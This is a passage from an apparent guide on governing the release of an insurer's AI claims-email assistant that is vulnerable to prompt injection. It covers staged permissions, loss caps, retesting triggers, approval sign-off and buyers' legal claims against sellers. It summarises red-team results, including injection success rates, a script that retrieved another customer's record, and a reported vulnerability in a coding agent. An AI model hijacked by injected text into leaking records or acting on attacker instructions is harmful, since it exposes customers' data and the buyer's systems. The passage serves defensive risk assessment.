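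Of 1,000 emails a week, the old assistant answered 900 without help, and the redesigned one answers 650. If each of the 250 extra emails left to staff takes six minutes, the insurer needs 25 more hours of staff time a week. The decision is to release the new assistant but let it answer only eight kinds of request, and only from verified customers.

### Do the limits destroy what the buyer paid for?

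A buyer who paid for an assistant that handles 90% of the mail may object to getting one that handles 65%. AgentDyn's results show that the problem can be much worse, because a perfectly secure agent that completes no tasks is worth nothing. Delay also means losing the work the agent could have done. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that this loss grows as agents take on the work of whole teams, although the damage they could do grows with their access.

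The insurer can recover some of the assistant's value by releasing it in stages. It could start by letting the assistant draft replies for staff to send, then let it send the eight standard replies itself. The emails that still go to staff would show which reply to add next. If 120 of those 350 emails are about when a payment will arrive, a ninth standard reply would bring the assistant back to handling 770 emails a week. Later, the insurer might let it settle claims of up to £100 each, up to a total of £2,000 a day. Even if an attacker controlled every decision, the loss could not exceed £2,000 a day as long as the cap held.

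This works because most claims mail is routine, but it works less well for an agent sold for its ability to act on whatever it read. If such an agent is safe only with most of its tools removed, the buyer paid for a level of safety the product never had. Releasing it anyway would not recover the money and might add the cost of a breach.

### What reopens the decision

The decision applies to the system that the testers attacked. Four kinds of change should reopen it.

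| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Resistance can fall as well as rise | Ordinary tasks, known attacks and adaptive attacks |
| New tool | A hijacked agent can do more | Permission checks on the tool, and attacks that aim to use it |
| New data | More people can put text in front of the model, or there is more to steal | The search for ways in, and attacks through the new source |
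| Connection to the buyer's network | An attacker can reach the buyer's systems through the agent | Permission checks on the buyer's side, and a test of the alarms |

A more capable model isn't always more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder reports browser tests in which Opus 5 without added safeguards did worse than the smaller Sonnet 5 (3.7% versus 0.93%). After a model change, the owner of the claims assistant could probably repeat its tests in a day or two, since the program around the model stays the same.

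A run of refused tool calls in the logs can also be a reason to re-examine the system. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so the refusals may be an early sign of one. The permission should have an expiry date, perhaps six months away, in case something changes and nobody reports it.

### Who signs, and when can the buyer claim against the seller?

The person whose budget and customers would suffer if the system failed should sign the approval. For the claims assistant, that is the head of claims. The head of security signs a narrower statement that the tests took place as described and the limits work. If the system handles personal records, someone responsible for data protection should also agree. The red team can describe how the system fails, but it shouldn't approve the release because its members can't say how much failure the business can accept. The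 approval document should list the permitted uses, the limits, the remaining risk in numbers, the expiry date and the person who can switch the system off.

A successful injection rarely gives the buyer a claim against the seller by itself, since almost any application built on a language model is vulnerable to some form of prompt injection. The buyer normally has to show that a statement in the contract was untrue when the seller made it and that this caused a loss, and has to notify the seller by the contract's deadline. The exact requirements depend on the contract and its governing law.

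How much a test result proves against the seller depends on the wording of the seller's statement. Suppose the insurer's seller stated that the assistant could open only the sender's own records. The testers' script retrieved another customer's record directly, without involving the model, which contradicts the statement and is easy to repeat in front of an expert. If the seller promised only "reasonable measures" against prompt injection, 4 successes in 20 attempts would prove much less, because the buyer would have to show what a reasonable company was doing at the time.

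An unanswered vulnerability report can be stronger evidence than a new attack because it shows what the seller knew. If a seller received a report like the one Embrace The Red sent to Windsurf and then declared that it knew of no open vulnerabilities, the declaration would be false. The sources on Windsurf don't show what it told Cognition. A seller that discloses such a report before signing will usually have protected itself.

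The buyer also has to show that the flaw existed at closing, by reproducing the attack on the forensic copy. If a supplier hosts the model and has since replaced it, the buyer may no longer be able to reproduce the injection, but it can still demonstrate a missing permission check in the seller's code. The buyer shouldn't leave the flaw open to strengthen its case. Once it has the copy and has given notice, it can repair the live system the same day.
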